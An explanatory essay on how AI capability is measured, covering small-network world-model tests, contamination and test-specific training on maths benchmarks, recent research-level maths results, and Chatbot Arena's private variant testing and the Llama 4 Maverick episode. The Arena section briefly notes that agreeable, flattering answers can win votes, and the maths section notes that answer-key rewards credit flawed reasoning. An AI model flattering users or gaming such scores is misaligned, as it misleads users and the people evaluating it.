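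The orbit network did badly, giving similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in similar ones. An Othello network scored 0.70 for agreement on the same board and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84. On this measure, learning to predict moves had not made the network rely more on the board. It tended to treat different boards as equivalent if they allowed the same next moves.

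The Othello result is compatible with the earlier editing experiments, because a network can use the board to predict moves without relying on it when learning something new from 100 examples. Another result in the same paper shows that the network had learned something useful about boards. When Vafa and colleagues trained it to identify which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network that had not first learned to predict moves.

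Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the orbit network to predict the force on a planet. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions:

| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
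| Sample 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. When the predictions came from a simple control program that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

The table is good evidence that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence for Vafa and colleagues' claim that the network behaves as if it makes up a different law for each sample. The five samples were random draws from one set of test orbits, and symbolic regression always returns some formula. If no simple formula fits, it can easily return a different one each time.

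The control also had an advantage, since a light planet's own mass can hardly be inferred from its orbit. The researchers partly made up for this by including two true force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. In a separate test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that mass didn't matter, but the network's predictions were still poor.

### Kepler's network and Newton's

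Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of the failure to how the orbit network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own arbitrary token, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions had no more in common than distant ones. Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates only roughly from these tokens even after training, with an *R*² of 0.86. Errors in position make distances inaccurate too, which makes it hard for the network to learn a law that depends on distance.

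Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, in a simpler setting with a sun of fixed mass. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, it encoded the shape of the ellipse almost exactly (*R*² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the force almost exactly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because over a short interval Δ*t*

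next position ≈ current + (current − previous) + acceleration × Δ*t*²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now.

Liu and colleagues had to know the form of Newton's law to choose a limit of two positions. Their experiment shows that a transformer can learn to calculate forces, but not that it would do so without such a hint. The network that fitted ellipses also predicted orbits more accurately, because small errors in recent positions affected it less. Researchers who kept whichever change reduced prediction error would therefore have chosen it over the network that calculated forces.

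### What small networks can show about large ones

These experiments show that excellent prediction doesn't guarantee that a system, whatever its size, has learned the underlying rule. They are much weaker evidence that frontier models, the most capable ones available, have failed to learn the rules of their subjects. The taxi and orbit networks received only directions or coordinates, whereas a frontier model has trained on many explanations of Newton's law and can reason in steps or write a program to do the calculation.

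Vafa and colleagues also tested some large general models. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues for each set, and it scored 0.21 on the same-state test. In the 2025 study, the researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's path and the true force at 10 of its 450 points. They asked the models for the other values without saying that the numbers were forces, and most of the answers were poor.

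Those three models could all state Newton's law, so their failure was in recognising where it applied or in using it. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and the models' developers have since released much stronger ones. One newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has built symbolic models of the rules of unfamiliar games, which is closer to what Vafa and colleagues were looking for.

The effect of training data may be a better guide to large models than any particular score. Human writing is arguably more like championship games than random walks, because people mostly record actions that make sense. If so, a model trained only on text might be least reliable when something unusual happens. Developers now also train models on the models' own attempts at tasks, which should help because those attempts include many mistakes.

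A patchwork of local rules could be considered a lesser degree of understanding. The taxi networks fit this description well, since one usually failed after a single detour while another coped when half its turns were random. Beckmann and colleagues likewise recommend asking how well a network represents its surroundings, keeps track of its position and chooses a direction, rather than whether it "has a world model". Established scientific laws also have limits. Kepler's ellipses become inaccurate when a third heavy body is nearby, and Newton's law is slightly off for Mercury.

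If understanding comes in degrees, prediction error on familiar cases is a poor measure of it, because the network that fits ellipses would score higher than the one that calculates forces. A better measure is how far conditions can change before the predictions fail. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to do better on this measure, but they did not test it. Researchers did test it for taxi routes, using detours. They needed only a map of legal turns, not access to the inside of the network, but nobody has an equivalent map for most of what people ask language models to do.

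## Mathematics: from school problems to open research problems

People can check a model's mathematical answers reliably, because a sum has a right answer and each step of a proof either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't. Scores have also risen a great deal. When OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, in 2021, language models did poorly on them. By 2024 the best models were getting nearly all of them right, and several groups of researchers had found reasons to distrust the scores. In 2026, models were answering questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer, so at least part of the improvement extended beyond the tests.

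### A fresh set of school problems

In one GSM8K question, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week, and the model must work out how many pages he writes in a year. No question needs more than addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By June 2024, reported scores for the top models were above 95%, but the questions and answers had been on the web for three years, so a model could have trained on them.

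For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model. They called the new set GSM1k and took the same approach as the researchers who rebuilt ImageNet's test set. To check that the two sets matched, they showed people four old problems and one new one and asked them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was no harder.

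The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models dropped at almost every size, while the frontier models of the time dropped little or not at all. Every model had dropped by a similar amount on the rebuilt ImageNet test, but here the drop varied by developer, which suggests differences in training data. Models that were more likely to reproduce the exact wording of GSM8K also tended to drop further, though this accounted for only about a third of the variation.

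Even the inflated scores mostly reflected real ability. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems, which it could not have seen, but still solved more than half of them. Mistral's largest model showed no drop, unlike the rest of its family. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had kept GSM8K out of the training data for only that model. They suspected that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not its training data included the test.

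### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. It filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the test, all requiring the same reasoning, and ran 25 models on them. Changing the names had little effect on scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more, though GPT-4o lost almost nothing and the largest losses were among small open models. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of that model's scores on the new versions, which is what contamination would produce.

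Mirzadeh and colleagues also pointed to the spread in scores among the 50 versions. One model's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and another's about 15. They argued that a child who really understood the arithmetic would not vary so much, but a child who understood it and made careless slips would. Someone who gets each question right with probability 0.85 has a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 points, on a test of 100 questions, so the best and worst of 50 such tests would typically be about 16 points apart. The drop from the old questions to the new ones is better evidence. However, all the models took the same 100 originals, so if those had slightly easier numbers than the variants, every model's score would drop a little.

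Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores much more. In one item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The drop on these items ranged from 17.5 points for o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, to more than 65 points for the small Phi-3-mini.

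From this, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current language models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated steps from their training data. The kiwi mistake is consistent with that, but it could also be a habit learned from school problems. These rarely include a number that doesn't matter, so anyone who practises on enough of them learns to use every number. Most models did no better after seeing eight worked versions of the same question without the extra clause. But some weaker models improved a lot, which is hard to explain if the fault is built into all such systems.

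These results describe models from 2024 and earlier. Frontier models have since solved much harder problems, so changing the numbers in a school question is unlikely to cause them difficulty. Their success is only indirect evidence about whether irrelevant clauses still mislead them, since research problems seldom include such clauses.

### Practising for the test

A developer can raise a model's GSM8K score by training it on hundreds of thousands of similar word problems, even if none of the test questions are in the training data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from contamination, in which the model has trained on the test questions themselves. Training on similar problems breaks no rule, but it makes comparison with a model that hasn't done so misleading.

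They collected 56 models and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to describe such practice in their reports. Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers fitted a formula that separates the two effects:

accuracy = *r* + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N*

Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, *c* is the point where models start to beat guessing, and α is how fast they improve after that. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. That lead was 19.1 points on GSM8K and 7.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects.

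The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, which for GSM8K was about 600,000 worked problems from other sources. Older models improved a lot and newer ones only a little, so the newer models' lead shrank to 0.5 points on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero.

A lead can disappear for other reasons, so they also tried to create one. Using only older models, they fine-tuned a copy of each on the practice problems. The copies led the originals by 22.3 points on GSM8K, but after all the models were fine-tuned on those problems, the lead fell to 0.6 points. In another experiment, they took two tests on which newer models had no lead and rewrote them in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models then led by 11 or 12 points. The questions had not changed, so the lead came from the newer models being better at multiple choice, not from memorised answers.

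At equal computing power, the newer models had almost no lead left. Models with more computing power still did better after the adjustment, so the experiment doesn't show that all progress on GSM8K was an illusion. The practice also produced real learning, since the older models could solve far more school problems afterwards. The experiment mainly undermines the second inference, that an ability carries over to other tasks. The 19-point lead on GSM8K mostly reflected which developers had made their models practise, rather than which models were generally better.

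Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training for the test to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave some runners an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers think a ban on training for the test would be just as futile, and recommend giving every model the same practice before comparing them. Outsiders can do this with models whose weights anyone can download, but not in the same way with most of the frontier models at the top of today's leaderboards.

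### Answers that a program can check

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that mathematics became a popular proxy for reasoning because its problems are well-posed and the answer is often a single number that a program can compare with the key. The same comparison can also serve as a training signal in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

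One common version has the model attempt each problem several times and scores every attempt against the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two reach the right answer. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the words of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, without anyone showing the model how to solve the problem. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, which is Minsky's flat ground. The same happens if all eight succeed, so developers need a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

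Mathematics with an answer key therefore meets the conditions that AlphaZero's training depended on. But the key gives only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the right number by bad reasoning earns full reward. Proofs can't be graded this way because they have no final number to compare.

In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao expected the difficulty of grading proofs to hold models back at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a proof-writing contest for school students. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," he said of the proofs a model would produce in training. The next month OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's problems, enough for a gold medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Three former medallists graded the proofs for the company. OpenAI described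 the model as a general reasoner not specially trained for the Olympiad, but it published few details, so outsiders couldn't confirm that.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, built FrontierMath to stay hard for longer than GSM8K had. Mathematicians wrote new problems for it, mostly with answers that a program can check, and Epoch kept nearly all the problems private. When it launched in late 2024, every model solved less than 2% of the problems, according to a summary on downes.ca. A harder set of 50 research-level problems, called Tier 4, followed in July 2025, and the best model scored about 5% on it.

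In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 now had 43 problems. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on it and then solved the last problem that had defeated every model. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

The 5% and 97.6% scores come from different versions of the exam, but corrections can't explain most of the difference. Even if 42% of the old Tier 4 problems had an error that made the official answer wrong, a perfect model would still have scored about 58%. OpenAI also paid for the creation of Tiers 1 to 4, as Epoch AI discloses. According to The Decoder, this funding became public only after an OpenAI model had set a record on the benchmark. That doesn't prove anything improper happened, but sceptics had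 good reason to ask for problems whose answers nobody could have leaked.

### Problems that nobody had solved

The answer to an unsolved problem cannot have leaked into a model's training data. In 2026, AI companies and mathematicians announced that models had solved several such problems. In May, OpenAI reported that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, had previously objected to treating such solutions as a measure of progress, because many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved were obscure and needed only a small change to a known technique. But he regards the unit distance result and two others as a watershed, because many mathematicians had worked on those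 problems and published partial results.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites Tao's objections to treating company announcements as evidence. Companies announce their successes but not their failures, so readers don't know how many problems a model was given. Companies also often don't disclose the costs or the help mathematicians gave, and part of a solution may already have been in the literature.

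Their benchmark fixes the list of problems in advance. Bloom picked the problems he thought most interesting and difficult from 652 open Erdős problems, and these became 68 conjectures. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It works alone, without internet access, and gets one attempt per conjecture with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

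Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from September. Only one of five models, GPT-6 Astra, solved any of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247, scoring 3%.

That score depended heavily on the budget. Astra solved three more conjectures in further attempts with more money and other settings, in runs that each cost between $363 and $1,384. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts together, compared with about $20,000 on the official run. Astra solved the two conjectures from the official run consistently, one in all six of its attempts and the other in all four.

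The score may also understate mathematical ability, because a model has to translate its argument into Lean. The natural-language disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, counting anyone's solutions, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month. Bloom had chosen the list before the release, so this is a rare case where outsiders can compare a company's announced successes with problems it did not select.

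### Proofs that experts have to read

The First Proof project tests models on questions that arose in mathematicians' own work. The contributors have proved the answers but not published them, so every problem is solvable and no solution is in the training data. The organisers wanted new problems partly because existing benchmarks had become vulnerable to reinforcement learning, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea.

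In the first round, in February 2026, public models produced confident proofs of all ten statements, but only two passed expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI believed at least six proofs from an internal model, which had worked alongside human experts, were probably correct. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of them. The organisers set no formal grading scheme for that round.

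They ran the systems themselves from the second round on, and had expert referees grade anonymous submissions. In June at least one of four systems produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. By October the organisers had added negative marks for wrong proofs, since a plausible but false proof wastes the time of whoever reads it. Each system had 24 hours, one attempt per problem and no human help. Some entries put a harness around a model, meaning software that controls its prompts, memory and tools. First Proof (2026) and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) give these results:

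| System | Underlying models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and models from Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No added harness | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (withheld five answers) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

A harness can raise or lower a model's score. ProofCouncil and MerLean were both built on Astra, but ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra alone, while MerLean solved fewer. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 for the whole test, compared with $36 for Astra alone. With only ten problems, most of these differences are uncertain. A score of seven is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the June and October results, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

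Astra's 7 out of 10 here is consistent with its 3% on the Erdős set. The First Proof problems had known proofs of at most 12 pages, and the model could answer in ordinary mathematical prose. No one had solved the Erdős conjectures, and the model had to write its answers in Lean.

The founding paper, *First Proof* (2026), describes the test as covering only the final and best-specified stage of research, after someone has chosen the question and the framework. Referees also found weaknesses that a Lean check would miss. They judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, so a mathematician reading the others could not easily tell which ideas were new.

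### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had expanded this kind of testing because its existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Dividing the number of families by the number of problems would not give a success rate, because a family can hold several results and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

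Some parts of the release have been checked more thoroughly than others. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Anyone with a computer can confirm that those proofs are valid. A person still has to check that each Lean statement matches the original question, and no program can determine whether a result is new or worth having.

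Experts still need to check the remaining proofs, and they had barely started. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, leaving 719, and revised 14 others. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the breakthroughs as confirmed by an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed the findings. The release includes claims about some of the most famous questions in mathematics, such as a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts normally take months or years to accept results that important.

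The proofs are easier to check than OpenAI's account of how the model found them. OpenAI told Scientific American that a single agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt, but it did not publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised people to "treat any claims about one-shotting problems with a single agent as unverified" until others can use the model.

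This doubt matters for judging what the model can do unaided, but it doesn't reduce the value of the mathematics. A valid proof of an open conjecture is equally useful however it was found, whereas a high GSM8K score means little if the answers leaked. Even counting only the Lean-checked results, progress that began with word problems has led to useful work outside any test.

To get from GSM8K to this point, developers added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and far more computing power, and moved to a harder test each time the old one saturated. The resulting systems were still extensions of the language models researchers criticised in 2024. Anyone who had concluded from the kiwi problem that the approach was near its limit would have repeated Dreyfus's mistake about chess.

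### Whether mathematics improves anything else

A model could become excellent at mathematics and remain poor at everything else. Huan and colleagues tested whether this happens by training Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it attempted the same problems itself and received a reward when its final answer was right. The table shows scores out of 100 before and after training.

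| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical exam questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
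| Spotting false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two methods produced nearly equal scores in mathematics, so a mathematics leaderboard would have shown little difference between them. But the model trained by imitation got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions, while the one trained by reinforcement learning improved on every test in the table. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared more than 20 models from other developers.

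Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model less, because it strengthens some of the things the model already does, whereas imitation pulls it toward another model's way of writing. Measurements of the two models' internal activity and choice of words support this. Later in 2025 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found that the amount a model forgets depends on how far training moves its answers on the new task from its original ones. In a small-scale experiment, a model trained by imitation forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning when the researchers chose examples close to what the model already produced, so imitation itself may not cause the forgetting.

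Some of the numbers probably exaggerate both the benefit and the harm. The planning test uses yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so a score of 10.7 is worse than guessing. The untrained model must often have failed to give a usable answer, and some of its large gain probably came from learning to give one. The imitating model's score of 2.3 on a yes-or-no test of spotting false statements suggests that it had stopped answering in the expected form, rather than accepting nearly every false statement. Even the better model's 40.7 on that test is below chance.

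The gains of 15 points in science and 11 in programming are more convincing, but both subjects use reasoning much like that in mathematics. Following instructions requires less of that kind of reasoning, and it improved by less than a point. These results are decent evidence that training on mathematics can help with related subjects without harming other abilities, at least in one fairly small model. They are weak evidence that getting better at mathematics improves a model's judgement or conversation.

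The training method seems to transfer to more domains than the skill it produces. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said that the reinforcement learning system behind the Olympiad result had also helped train ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and a model that came second in a programming contest. As with AlphaZero, though, engineers had to give the system a way to score success in each new domain. Programming contests provide a score automatically, but a request for help comforting a friend or improving a cover letter has no answer key, so developers have to base the score on people's opinions.

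## Chatbot Arena: choosing the best of many private entries

Chatbot Arena, a website that university researchers launched in 2023, ranks language models using millions of votes from people on which of two responses they prefer. This allows it to compare models on tasks that have no answer key. In 2025 it was at the centre of a dispute over developers who privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

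A visitor types any question and gets answers from two models, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". They can continue the conversation for as long as they like before voting that A is better, B is better, the two are tied or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote so that nobody can judge a model by its reputation (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024, and that the votes agreed well with experts' ratings. Visitors keep writing new questions, so there is no fixed answer key to leak into a model's training data.

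### From votes to ratings

A simple win percentage would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena, as the site is now called, uses the Bradley-Terry model instead. This gives each language model a rating and predicts votes from the difference between two ratings. On Arena's scale, which resembles the one for chess players, the formula is

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

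where *a* and *b* are the two models' ratings. If A is 100 points ahead, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, and A should win 1/1.56, or about 64%, of the votes that aren't ties. Arena chooses the set of ratings that makes the actual votes most probable. Two models don't have to meet. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A's rating will be 200 points above C's, which predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time.

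Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to all of them would change no prediction. After about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's rating has a standard error of about 10 points.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under codenames and sends them the results privately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how developers used this option. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, they used a program to collect 5,864 battles and ask the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. They attributed ten to Google, seven to Amazon and none to academic laboratories. These counts are approximate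 because models are sometimes wrong about who made them.

Testing many variants raises the best score even if none of them is better than the rest. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. Some variants will be lucky in their voters and opponents. On average, the luckiest will score about 20 points above its true rating, so a company that publishes only the top score gains about 20 points without improving its model. The average gain is about 6 points with two variants, 15 with ten, and 22 with 50.

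Real variants usually differ in quality, so picking the top score also picks a better model. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, as large as the error, the best observed score will be about 28 points above the average variant's rating. Half of that gap is luck, as in the earlier calculation about gains on a benchmark, and the other half is a real difference, though only in how good the model is at winning Arena votes.

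Singh and colleagues tried this on the site by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can discard its lower scores benefits from noise.

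Arena had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues wrote in one place that their simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and in another, about 50 points from twenty. The two results can't come from the same settings, since more variants should produce a larger gain. For ten variants to produce a gain of 100 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than voting noise would produce. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The simple calculation above gives about 14 points for that case, because more votes mean smaller errors. A gain of 10 to 20 points is therefore much more plausible than 100.

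Choosing the luckiest variant undermines the first of the three inferences, that a score reflects the tested ability. But it can explain only a small part of the differences on the leaderboard. A model rated 20 points above its opponent is expected to get about 53% of the votes, while one rated 200 points above gets 76%. The advantage from luck also fades once new people vote on the published model. Kaggle has a similar safeguard in its secret test data, and researchers found little overfitting there.

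### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised the Arena score of one of its models, Maverick. The entry, called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had openly labelled the model experimental, but many people assumed it was the one they could download. When they tried the released version, it did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had done well with voters.

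Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles so that people could judge for themselves. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It then added the released version to the leaderboard, where it placed 32nd, according to press reports at the time.

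Lucky voting is unlikely to explain a fall of thirty places. In Singh and colleagues' tests, 17 points covered four places and 38 points covered nine, so a 20-point boost would have raised a model about five places in that part of the leaderboard. Most of the difference probably came from the customisation. The experimental model was better at winning votes, so its rating may have been accurate, but using that rating to advertise a different model was misleading.

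### What wins votes

Whether the customised model was also better in a broader sense depends on why people vote as they do. *Position* cites 2023 research showing that preferences for longer answers, and for answers in a particular position, can change rankings if nobody corrects for them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters favoured the model on the left in a new type of battle that Arena introduced in 2026.

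In August 2024, Arena's researchers tried to separate style from substance by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model for how much the two answers differed in length and in their use of headings, lists and bold type. The fitted model attributes part of each win to style and the rest to the language model. Of the style features, length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose.

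This correction may go too far, since a longer answer sometimes wins by giving more useful information. It also covers only features that a program can count, so it misses agreeableness. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed a different set of human preferences and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their own views. Arena's visitors may well do the same, and correcting for headings and length would not remove a flattering model's advantage.

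Style has some bearing on quality, because a clear, friendly answer is often more useful than a muddled one. Arena's ratings are a reasonable measure of what its visitors like in a short conversation, but a weaker measure of accuracy, particularly when visitors don't know enough about the subject to tell which answer is right.

### Training on the voters' questions

Developers whose models appear often also receive more of the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with a high of 3.3% for Reka, a small company. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies often have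 several of them.

Past questions are useful to developers because some are asked again. In Singh and colleagues' sample, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To measure how much a developer could gain from such data, they fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model on data containing different proportions of Arena conversations. They tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B.

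| Arena's share of the training data | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were highly specific to Arena. The evidence for that is thin, because a model can become much more helpful in conversation without learning any of the facts that MMLU tests. Arena objected that the experiment used no human votes, so it couldn't show how much the models would have gained on the real leaderboard. ArenaHard's rankings normally have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but the correlation may be lower for models that have trained on Arena's own questions.

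The copies probably learned something, just as the older models in the GSM8K experiment learned to solve more school problems with practice. If so, their higher scores reflect a real ability to answer the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask. The second inference, that this ability carries over to other users, is less certain because Arena's visitors are not typical of everyone who uses a chatbot. One release of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

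Singh and colleagues also objected to how Arena retired models. They found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena had officially listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort a ranking when the mix of questions changes. Questions in Russian, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but was retired early keeps a rating based mostly on English, and other models' ratings depend partly on their old battles with it. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the rest.

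### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. LMSYS, which then ran the site, had indeed described how it tested unreleased models (LMSYS, 2024). But Arena also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants at once, which suggests that the old rules were unclear about this.

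Arena's operators also defended the practice itself, arguing in a statement quoted by The Decoder that it is good if early testing helps developers make models that suit the preferences of millions of people. About two years after the launch, LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models, so private testing had become a large part of the site's work.

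Arena first proposed that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, a model's score would be marked provisional until it had 2,000 votes from after its release. By September 2025 LMArena had a broader rule, under which the score of any privately tested model is preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. How well this works depends on whether the private votes still count. If a model's score is 20 points too high by luck after 1,200 private votes, and the model then receives 2,000 fresh ones, an average over all the votes would still be about 7.5 points too high. Counting only the fresh votes would remove the excess.

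Another rule in Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), addresses the confusion over Maverick. As of April 2026, a developer that offers the public early access to a model on the site must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models.

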